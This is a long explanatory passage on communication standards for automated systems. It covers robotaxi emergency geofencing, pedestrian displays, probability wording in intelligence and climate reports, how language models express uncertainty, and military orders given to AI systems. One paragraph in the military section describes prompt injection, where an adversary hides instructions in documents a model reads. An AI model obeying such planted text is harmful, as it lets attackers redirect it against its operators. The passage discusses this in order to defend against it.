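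The closures that Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix were "pre-planned", according to the company's filing, so a feed could have alerted the cars to the closed ramp before any sign came into view. But publication is voluntary, coverage is uneven, and no feed will list a crash that happened two minutes ago. A car that avoids a road because of an outdated entry loses a few minutes, while a car that enters a work zone because the feed lists the road as open may hit someone. It would therefore be sensible to let a feed close a road to the car but never to let it overrule cones. This order of precedence is as important as the one between controllers and TCAS. California requires much less. The DMV's rules require companies to consider reliable public information "when appropriate" as they update their maps, but don't name a format or a feed.

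### Emergency orders to a whole fleet

Emergency officials need a quicker channel during fires, floods and police operations, and California now has one. Section 38751 of its Vehicle Code, in the text published by FindLaw, lets an emergency official send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that directs its cars to leave or avoid an area. The law took effect on 1 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that the DMV's matching regulations took effect the same day. Another law, described in IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), will let local authorities fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews.

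| What the company must do | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Answer its emergency telephone line with a human operator | 30 seconds | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Connect an official standing at a car to a human operator through the car's voice link | 30 seconds | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency message | 2 minutes | In force since 1 July 2026 |
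| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such messages | 30 business days | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Avoid obstructing emergency crews, or face fines of up to $10,000 | 30 minutes | Applies from 2028 |

The operator who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. This gives a police officer a person who can ask what the officer means, which the car's own software cannot reliably do.

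The two-minute limit applies to the company's order, not to the cars' departure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a stricter rule, under which cars inside the zone must leave and others may not enter. An early draft did prohibit driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency reopened it, but commenters objected that this exceeded the statute. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* accepts the objection, and the adopted definition requires the company only to "issue direction to its fleet". A company could therefore meet the deadline while one of its cars was still blocking a fire engine. The DMV says it may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate a zone, but a fire chief and a company lawyer could read these texts differently.

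The message has no standard syntax either. The statute lets officials identify the place by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary means, and send the message by any commonly available method. That makes the system easy for a small fire department to adopt, but each company can choose its own procedure for receiving messages, so a city with several fleets may have to send the same order several times. The statute does not require a readback of the location, which would be an easy way to catch a wrong street name. In July 2026, California congressman Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would set nationwide standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

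No-go areas work best when officials know the location and have some time. San Francisco used them in October to keep Waymo's cars away from much of the waterfront for Fleet Week, a naval festival (Barmann, *Tuesday Morning Topline*, 2026). They would not have helped the officer on Interstate 280. A car at freeway speed travels about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, but the officer needed it to slow down within seconds.

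### Signals from the car to people

Police and pedestrians also have to interpret signals from the car. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps on cars fitted with its Drive Pilot system, which can drive in slow freeway traffic while the person at the wheel does something else. The lamps light up when the system is driving, so an officer who sees the driver watching a film can tell that this may be legal. SAE International, an engineering society, recommends turquoise, which has the advantage that traffic lights, brake lamps and emergency vehicles do not use it.

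The same colour can come to mean two things. Some Chinese carmakers have fitted similar turquoise lamps that light up during assisted driving, when the human driver must still watch the road. A pedestrian who has learned that turquoise means "the car is driving itself" would be wrong about who is responsible. In both automated and assisted driving, the lamp does not show whether the car is going to stop.

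Designers have proposed displays with words, symbols or moving lights for that purpose. De Clercq, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, showed 28 people approaching cars through a virtual-reality headset and asked them to signal when they felt safe to cross. Only some of the cars yielded. Some had no display, and the others had brake lights at the front, a moving strip of light, a smiling face or the word "WALK". When a car yielded, people felt safe to cross for more of the time if it had a display. They understood the word immediately, but had to learn what the other three displays meant.

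This result supports the objection that people would have to learn each maker's display separately. *Taming the eHMI Jungle* (Dey et al., 2020) classified 70 different concepts for such displays. A pedestrian has a second or two to interpret one, and cannot be expected to know which company built the car. Written messages avoid the learning problem only for people who can read the language and make out the text from where they are.

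Supporters of displays reply that traffic lights were once unfamiliar too, and that makers could agree on one design as they did on turquoise. People would then know what the display means, but it could still be wrong. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *External Human-Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a room-sized simulator, where a display normally lit up only when the car was yielding. In two of the trials, the display lit up and the car kept coming. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants walked into the road. They had learned what the signal meant and had stopped checking it against the car's speed.

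Every make of car already gives pedestrians the same signal by slowing down. A display that could light up only while the brakes were slowing the car would add less advance warning than designers want, but it could not signal a stop that the car had not begun.

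## Words for probability in intelligence and warnings

The lamp on a driverless car is either on or off, but many warnings must express degrees of probability because they concern uncertain events, such as an attack or a flood. People usually give the odds in words like "likely" or "possible", and language models now read and write these words too. The reliability rating on the 1983 Soviet alert was one such word. In 1951, American intelligence officers had found that even careful readers can understand such words very differently.

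### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It called an attack "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. The phrase may have been easy to agree on because each member could take it to mean his own estimate.

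Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the meanings. They first listed eleven phrases with odds for each, but the evidence in intelligence work was too poor to support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five terms, from "almost certain" (about 93%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban modifiers such as "serious" or "distinct".

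Some colleagues laughed at the chart and others never looked at it. Kent called his most thoughtful opponents "the poets". They thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision and lost the shades of meaning in phrases like "may well". They also pointed out that many readers would ignore the definitions, which Kent conceded. Nobody had the authority to enforce the chart, since a junior drafter could hardly tell the head of the CIA that he could not use a phrase he had just added. Analysts of aerial photographs had their own scale, on which "possible" meant roughly what Kent called "probable". Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, and the introduction to a later reprint of his essay says that his efforts "did not prevail".

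A survey from the same period suggests that both sides were partly right. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to 41 expressions. For "probably", 90% of the analysts chose a figure within ten points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% came within ten points of the most common answer, and the answers clustered around two values. The policy officers tended to assign lower odds to the expressions than the analysts did. An agency could therefore have standardised "probably" with little trouble, but the analysts did not share a meaning for "serious possibility" that it could have adopted.

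### Three official scales

The United States adopted a binding rule only after two intelligence failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to require reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. The current US terms are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a third scale, set out in the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

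| Kent's chart | American ICD 203 | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| — | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
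| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| — | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The American bands meet at their edges. The British bands have gaps between them, so analysts must round. The British yardstick also has no term for exactly even odds. The IPCC's bands overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A 40% chance of an attack would be called "unlikely" in an American report, a "realistic possibility" in a British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale.

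All three systems also separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the evidence. An analyst may judge an attack 70% likely based on one doubtful source or on years of good reporting. ICD 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

### A decision at 65%

Suppose a city can evacuate a district at a cost of 65 million dollars, and that this would prevent 100 million dollars of losses if a flood came. If *p* is the probability of the flood, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of evacuating, the city gains on average by evacuating when

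*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L* = 0.65

A forecast that uses "likely" in the IPCC's sense means a probability of at least 66%. That meets the 65% threshold for evacuation, but only narrowly, and the IPCC treats its boundaries as fuzzy. In the American sense, "likely" could mean 75%, which would justify the evacuation, or 55%, in which case the city would spend 65 million dollars to avoid an expected loss of 55 million. If every value in the American range were equally common, two in five such forecasts would fall below the threshold.

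If an AI agent copied "likely" from a climate assessment into an intelligence briefing, readers could take the word to mean a different probability and make a different decision. A readback would not catch the error, because the word itself would be unchanged. The briefing would have to state which scale the word came from or include the percentages.

### Whether readers follow a scale

An official definition helps only if readers apply it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people statements that used the terms of ICD 203 and asked what probability each one conveyed. Without definitions, 32% of the answers matched the official ranges. Adding a link to the full table, or a note that appeared when readers hovered over the term, made little difference. When the range appeared in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the share rose to 66%. David Budescu and colleagues (2014)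 tested the IPCC's terms in 24 countries and found that readers tended to interpret them as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the range to the sentence brought readers closer to the official meaning.

Even when readers in Wintle's experiment had the range in front of them, about a third of their answers fell outside it. One reason is that readers also consider the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that people read the same word as a higher chance when an event is common or its consequences are severe. War is rare and severe, so its rarity lowers the chance readers infer while its severity raises it, and a writer cannot easily predict how a reader will interpret the word.

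ICD 203 requires analysts to use its terms but not to print the percentages, although the percentages made the difference in the experiments. British assessments display the yardstick as a chart, and Defence Intelligence has published one to explain its updates on the war in Ukraine. A chart is easier to consult than a link, but the reader must still look away from the sentence. Writers do not always follow the scales. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied theirs inconsistently. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst recalls that very few of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the ICD 203 framework, and proposes four broad bands instead of seven. This is one person's experience, but Kent had also found that eleven terms were too many.

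### How language models read the words

Language models, which learned these words from human writing, use them roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions. They asked each question ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

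The models also gave slightly higher numbers than people to most of the other words. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. A patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore picture a smaller risk than the number the model gives the word. The gap is modest for most of the larger models, and much smaller than the disagreement on Kent's board. The human figures are averages, though, so many readers would misunderstand even a model that matched those averages perfectly.

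Petridis and colleagues also tested each model's consistency. They gave it a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would produce an average error of 25 points, and four small models did worse. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, once misread the direction of the scale in its reasoning and gave "impossible" a 90% chance.

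A probability word is easier to interpret alone than in practice, where it is attached to a claim that the model may already treat as true or false. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) first asked 94 people to read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimate how sure Maria was. The participants knew nothing about her boss. Seven of ten models gave numbers similar to people's. The researchers then used statements that a reader could know to be true or false. Whether a statement is true should not affect the estimate of the speaker's confidence, but the models gave higher numbers when it was true. People made the same mistake to a much smaller degree.

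In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two invented studies that both called their finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main driver of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. An editor might welcome the second headline because the link is false, but a model that summarises intelligence has to report how sure the source was. The same behaviour would weaken surprising warnings, which are the ones readers most need. The models in that experiment are old, and it is unclear how much of the effect remains in current ones. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that context also affected models of the same period in another way, since they diverged further from people when the setting was Chinese.

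### Whether a model's own "likely" means anything

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, put probabilities into words. The models were given sets of 100 simulated predictions on subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants. They had to pick one of the IPCC's seven phrases for the likelihood and another phrase for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrases for the same input, but their choices did not reliably become stronger as the numbers rose, and they did considerably worse on certainty than on likelihood. The score tests the order of the phrases and penalises a model for leaving some unused, so it does not show how often predictions labelled "likely" had a probability between 66% and 100%. Giving the models the summary statistics did not solve the problem, which suggests that they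 have trouble choosing the words rather than reading the data.

A model that used "likely" in its own way could still be useful if it did so consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models with 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. For GPT-5, these averages predicted confidence on new questions of the same kind with an error of 11 percentage points, and on different kinds of questions with an error of 26 points. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order of confidence from one task to another, but this was partly because the models were more confident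 when they did not hedge. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model.

A model can be confident in this sense and still be wrong, since it can give the same wrong answer every time. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, examined how well the phrases predict whether an answer is right. They scored the models' answers using the average values people gave to 115 phrases. A standard measure of such scores is how often a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 50% being chance. The human values did better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the result was 41%, so its more confident wording was, if anything, a sign of error.

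### A separate scale for each model

Duan and colleagues propose to fit the scale to the model. Their method, VOCAL, collects a model's answers to questions with known solutions and gives each phrase a score *c* between 0 and 1. If an answer contains several phrases, the method averages their scores. It then adjusts the scores to make the following penalty as small as possible across all the answers:

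−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*)

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A high score on a wrong answer costs a lot, and so does a low score on a right one. If a phrase always appeared alone, its best score would simply be the share of answers containing it that were right. A further term pulls the scores of similar phrases together, because some phrases are too rare to judge separately.

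With its own scale, GPT-4o rose from 41% to around 60% on the mathematics problems and reached 70% on science questions. This is an improvement, but it is far from a guarantee that a confident answer is right. Some of the fitted values look odd. On the science questions, "very likely" scored 0.355 for GPT-4o, against 0.853 for people, and "likely" scored zero. "Can" and "reasonable to assume" also scored exactly 0.355, possibly because the method had few examples of these phrases. The zero for "likely" is not enough to conclude that GPT-4o is always wrong when it uses the word.

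The drawback is that the word no longer has one meaning. A duty officer who received "likely" from three AI systems would need three conversion tables, and the developer would have to refit each table when its model changed. Liu and Cohan's results suggest that one model may even need different tables for different subjects, although scales fitted to one model worked moderately well on others, scoring between 60% and 72% on the science questions. Software could apply the right table automatically, but a person reading the original sentence would still give the word its ordinary meaning.

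The alternative is to adapt the model to its readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures a model's confidence and trains the model to use the phrase that people associate with that level. This is better for warnings, because it is easier to train one model than to teach thousands of readers its habits. Private scales are more useful when a program decides which answers a person should check.

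### Numbers instead of words

One remedy is to replace the words with a number, such as "70%". According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976. The UK government still prefers words because it considers that most judgements do not rest on quantitative data and that a figure would look too precise. The IPCC, by contrast, prefers a probability or a range when there is enough information to support one.

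An analyst who cannot defend 70% can write "60 to 80%", so false precision is a weaker objection to numerical probabilities than it looks. Vague terms also lose information. When Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events to the broad categories that intelligence agencies use, the forecasts became less accurate, and those of the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

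Poor calibration is the more serious problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Changing the format does not improve calibration. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, however good or bad the explanations were. Developers can correct such figures when they have many past answers to check. Duan and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's confidence scores after the fact, reducing the average gap between score and accuracy from 13 percentage points to 3. There is no comparable record for invasions or nuclear attacks, so nobody can check in the same way whether a model's forecasts of a rival's moves are well calibrated.

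In experiments with national security professionals, Friedman and colleagues (2017) found that people who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This runs against the common claim that officials will treat a number as more certain than it is. But when participants had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, especially those whose judgement was poor to begin with. These results support training the people who make estimates, and testing the models that do, more than they support hiding the figures from decision-makers. Wording still matters when probabilities are given as numbers. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

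For human readers, the evidence favours a word with its range in the same sentence, such as "likely (55–80%)". An AI system that already has a probability should not choose the word freely, because the models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* went wrong at that step. A short program can instead look up the phrase in the official table and print the range beside it. Two AI systems can exchange the number directly, but their message format also needs a way to state that no estimate is possible. Kent reserved "possible" for such cases, and the IPCC tells its authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they do not know. If the format requires a number, a system with no evidence may enter 50%, which the recipient will take for an estimate.

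The event needs a definition too. "A 65% chance of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951" would have settled the argument about odds, but readers could still have disagreed about whether a border raid counted as an attack.

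## Military orders in restricted language and in plain English

Armed forces have restricted the language of orders more tightly than intelligence agencies have restricted their words for probability, because a soldier under fire may have to act on an order at once. An official puzzled by a word in an intelligence estimate can ask its author what it means, as a State Department official did in 1951. Some armed forces have also tried to turn the language of orders into a code that machines can carry out. With language models, a commander could instead tell a machine what to do in plain English.

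### The order at Balaclava

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British commander Lord Raglan watched from high ground as Russian troops prepared to remove British guns they had captured on the Causeway Heights. He ordered the cavalry to "advance rapidly to the front" and try to prevent the enemy "carrying away the guns". Lord Lucan, the cavalry commander, was in the valley below and could not see the captured guns. By his own account, he asked the messenger which guns Raglan meant, and the messenger waved towards the end of the valley, where the Russians had a battery of their own. The Light Brigade charged that battery, and about 110 of the brigade's roughly 670 men died.

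Freestone (2026), in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, cites the charge as a classic case of a vague order that led to disaster. Raglan's words made sense to anyone who could see what he saw. A modern staff could replace them with wording that does not depend on the reader's position:

| Raglan's words | Readings they allowed | Restricted wording |
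|---|---|---|
| "to the front" | Up to the heights, or down the valley | To Redoubts 1 to 3 on the Causeway Heights (with map references) |
| "the guns" | The captured British guns, or the Russian battery | The captured British guns in Redoubts 1 to 3 |
| "try to prevent" | Threaten the enemy, or attack at any cost | Occupy the redoubts. Do not attack the battery at the end of the valley |
| "immediate" | At once, or as soon as infantry arrives in support | Start now. Do not wait for infantry |

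Fixed formats help officers notice what they have left out. NATO and American forces use one called SMEAC, after its headings: situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. Under "situation", Raglan would have had to describe the captured guns, which Lucan could not see.

On the radio, call signs identify who is speaking to whom, and procedure words replace whole sentences. "Roger" means only that the speaker has received a message, while "wilco" means the speaker will also carry it out. Operators ask to hear a message again with "say again", because "repeat" is an order for artillery to fire the same mission again. Brevity codes shorten tactical instructions. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at any target it has not identified as friendly, but under "weapons tight" it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. These codes settle in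 advance whether a gunner may fire at an unidentified aircraft, a decision that an order such as "be careful what you shoot at" would leave to each gunner.

A back brief, in which the receiver explains in their own words what they are going to do, is a better check than readback for the kind of error that sent the Light Brigade against the wrong guns. Readback would not have prevented the charge, because Lucan could have repeated "the guns" and still had the wrong ones in mind. If he had sent word that he was about to charge the battery, Raglan could have stopped him, although the Russians might have removed the guns Raglan meant while a rider went up the hill and back.

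Armies also leave some decisions open on purpose. Under mission command, which NATO has adopted as its general approach, a commander sets the goal and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to reach the goal. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian definition of a commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". Knowing the intent helps subordinates when an order is badly worded. If Lucan had known that Raglan wanted to keep the captured guns, he would have had a reason to question an attack on different ones.

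### Orders as data

A battle management language (BML) gives each part of an order its own field, so that software can interpret it. The researchers Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb developed a grammar for such a language. With fields like theirs, Raglan's order would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Army headquarters |
| Who carries it out | Cavalry Division |
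| What (a verb from a fixed list) | Occupy |
| Where | Coordinates of Redoubts 1 to 3 |
| When | Start at once |
| Why | Prevent removal of the captured guns |
| Label, for later orders and reports to refer to | Cavalry-4 |

The current standard is C2SIM, which connects simulators to the command systems that staffs use to direct operations. According to the *C2SIM Specification*, a short guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the standard is based on a formal model of the information systems must share, with an extension for land operations. Software turns this model into a template and checks each message against it. C2SIM standardises the content of messages but lets each user choose how to send them.

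In an exercise, a staff officer enters an order in the command system, which sends it through a server to a simulator. An interface there converts the task into the simulator's own commands. The simulated unit then moves, and its position and status reports return through the server to the officer's screen. An uncrewed vehicle would need a similar interface to turn the order's location into a route and its verb into a programmed behaviour. OpenC2SIM's *Welcome to the C2SIM Project Home* provides software that includes interfaces for two simulators, VR-Forces and VBS3. The OpenC2SIM server also translates between four versions of the language, because countries have updated their systems at different times.

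The template can help detect a missing field, but not coordinates for the wrong location. The Defence Modelling & Simulation Office's *Defence Modelling & Simulation (M&S) Standards Profile* (2025) lists the simulation standards that the British defence ministry approves. It warns that participants must still agree on the content of their data models so that everyone knows what the data represent.

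NATO has tested these languages for well over a decade. In 2009 experienced officers acting as a brigade staff used a BML to direct simulated Canadian, French, Norwegian, British and American units in a counter-insurgency scenario. Despite difficulties, the trial succeeded as a proof of principle. Work on a formal standard went more slowly than most participants wanted, and the next NATO research group used a format from an American project instead. A later group tested C2SIM in 2019 at CWIX, NATO's annual interoperability exercise, and the open-source tools include a version made for CWIX in 2024. More than 4,000 people from over 40 nations took part in CWIX in June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Force Training Centre's *CWIX 2026. Interoperability That Delivers* (2026). That turnout reflects interest in connecting systems of all kinds and is little evidence of how many armies use C2SIM.

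The evidence of C2SIM's use comes from simulation and experiments rather than combat. Britain added it to its approved list in October 2020 and marked two older formats as superseded. The NATO group behind the current work still describes connecting allies' systems "simply by turning them on and authenticating" as a future goal. Uncrewed vessels have a separate NATO standard. Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO's MUS jigsaw* (2025) reports that a task force in the Baltic sent data from uncrewed vessels to an analysis tool at NATO's naval command. Collecting a vessel's data is easier than getting the vessel to interpret an order.

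### Freestone's case against plain English

Freestone argues that language models do not remove the need for such restrictions. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural language is ambiguous and depends on context.
2. Programming languages are neither ambiguous nor dependent on context, because their designers made them for giving commands.
3. Military language lies between the two, since training and fixed formats reduce its ambiguity without removing it.
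4. Systems that take instructions in natural language therefore remain unsuited to high-stakes tasks, even as the models improve.

An example from the psychologist Steven Pinker shows how much readers infer. Told that Ralph is an elephant, that elephants live in Africa and that elephants have tusks, people infer that Ralph shares Africa with other elephants but has his own tusks, although nothing in the grammar distinguishes the two cases. Freestone attributes this practice of leaving things unstated to the evolution of language among people who both cooperated and competed, and concludes that better models cannot fix a weakness in the language itself.

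Ambiguous words do not always cause misunderstanding. Freestone gives the example of asking an agent to book a flight for "next Wednesday, some time around 7". An assistant that knows the user's calendar and past trips can often work out what the user wants, and can otherwise ask. Freestone's low opinion of agents is based on systems from about the start of 2025, and newer models handle context far better. It is less certain that they ask when they should, since even a model trained to ask about incomplete instructions did not always do so.

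The second premise overstates the advantage of programming languages. They fix what an instruction means to the machine, but the instruction may still not be what the person wanted, which is why programs have bugs. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan reportedly changed the battery in a satellite navigation receiver, which then showed his own position instead of the target's. He passed on those coordinates in the correct form, and the bomb killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. Formal languages are also hard to write under pressure, and they cover only what their designers foresaw. An officer who suddenly has to escort refugees through a minefield can't use a battle management language (BML) that has no verb for it.

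Freestone is right that military language lies between the two, but this weakens the conclusion. Armies entrust lives to a partly ambiguous language because shared training and the chance to ask questions make up for much of what the words leave out. Freestone replies that machines should have to do better than people, since an army can punish an officer for a careless or dishonest message but cannot court-martial a model. That is a good reason to hold a named person responsible for each order, but it has little to do with language, because an army cannot court-martial a machine programmed in code either.

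Deliberate attacks support Freestone's conclusion better than misunderstandings do. Conventional software can keep its instructions separate from the data it processes, whereas a language model receives both as text. An enemy could therefore hide an instruction in a document the model will read, a technique known as prompt injection. Freestone acknowledges that databases have had a similar weakness. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to do this for language models. Fixed input formats make such attacks harder but do not prevent them all. A model that reads text from untrusted sources should therefore not be able to take dangerous actions without a check that the text cannot influence.

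Freestone would limit language models to tasks such as summarising and translating, and would not let agents issue orders or connect directly to command systems. As a minimum safeguard, Freestone also recommends that any system instructed in plain language give a back brief. Several research groups have been building systems that do this.

### Turning speech into a plan

In *COA-GPT* (2024), an early system of this kind, a language model drafted possible plans and revised them in conversation with military staff. Newer systems are designed to extract a fixed structure from an order. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a model that reads a written operation order and lists its purpose, tasks, constraints and desired end state. One sample end state is "Enemy neutralized within the operational area". The entry is in the right field, but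 a machine would still need a definition of "neutralized", which could mean destroyed, captured or driven away.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026) converts an operator's commands for one spacecraft approaching another into a structured mission specification, and a separate check rejects manoeuvres that do not fit the map of permitted positions. The researchers prepared three sets of 100 commands, one of them in a terse radio style that did not appear in the examples used in development. They wrote each specification first and then generated a command from it, so every command had a known correct answer for scoring. This method leaves out the hardest orders, in which the speaker has not settled the details. The sets are also small for dangerous work, because a system that interpreted all 100 commands in a set correctly could still misinterpret up to about 3% of such commands, at the 95% confidence level.

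Another approach translates the order into logic. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026), the model writes formulas that fix what must happen and by when. For example, "reach area A within ten minutes and stay out of area B during that time" becomes

◇[0,10] *A* ∧ □[0,10] ¬*B*

where ◇ means "at some time in this period", □ means "throughout this period", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A filter then works backwards from the goal to find the positions from which the machine could reach it in time. If the order is impossible, the filter identifies the part that cannot be done and generates feedback. It cannot detect an order that is feasible but mistaken, such as the charge at Balaclava.

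Other designs ask a person for confirmation. The system in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) asks follow-up questions about vague commands to a team of robots, then shows its interpretation for confirmation. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system that shows the operator a short summary, the model's reasoning and the code for the drones, and runs nothing until the operator confirms.

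### Where confirmation can fail

These designs combine the strengths of both kinds of language. The person gives an order in their own words, the machine restates it in a fixed form, and the person confirms or corrects it before it is carried out. If Raglan had seen "Attack the battery at the end of the valley" on a screen, he would probably have caught the mistake without having to learn a formal language.

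The share of orders that still go wrong is

*e* = *m* × *s*

where *m* is the share that the machine misreads and *s* is the share of those misreadings that the person fails to notice. If a machine misread 5% of orders and the person missed one in five of the errors, 1% of all orders would go wrong. A headquarters that issued 200 orders a day would then carry out two wrong ones every day.

The value of *s* is likely to rise with use. After a hundred correct restatements, an officer may confirm the next one without reading it, as pedestrians stepped in front of a car whose display had always been right before. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that working out a decision from doctrine makes officers reconstruct the decision's context, and that a language model removes this work. An officer who has not done it is less likely to spot a restatement that is plausible but wrong.

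Omissions are harder to notice than errors. Freestone cites the wish to avoid casualties as an intent that commanders often leave unstated, and an officer may not notice that it is missing from an otherwise correct restatement. A required field for what the machine must not do would at least prompt the officer to consider it.

The officer may also approve something different from what the machine will do. The framework for drone swarms describes confirmation as "completely mitigating" the risk that the model introduces errors during execution, but an operator in a hurry will read the summary and skip the code. If the model wrote the summary and the code separately, they may not match. It would be safer for an ordinary program to generate the summary from the exact instructions the drones will follow.

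Checks after confirmation have a similar weakness. In *UAVGENT* (2026), a language model stores a summary of the user's instruction, repeatedly compares the drones' positions with it and corrects the drones if they deviate. If the summary is wrong, these corrections will keep the drones following the wrong instruction. Even a correct summary can go out of date. If a bus full of civilians stops beside a target after an officer has confirmed the attack, the machine still has an accurate record of an order that the officer would no longer give.

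## Standard languages for software agents, from KQML to MCP and A2A

An officer who gives a drone an order can read how the machine has interpreted it, but when one company's AI agent instructs another company's, there may be no person checking the interpretation. Suppose a battery is feeding 40 megawatts into the electricity grid, and the grid operator's agent asks the battery operator's agent to "hold output". The battery agent could take this to mean keeping the output at 40 megawatts or withholding it. If the grid operator needed the 40 megawatts and the battery stops, the operator must replace them within seconds. If the operator wanted the battery to stop because a power line was overloaded, keeping the output steady leaves the line overloaded. Computer scientists have designed languages for such exchanges since the early 1990s, and the early ones were intended to specify meaning more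 fully than those that companies use today.

### Messages as actions

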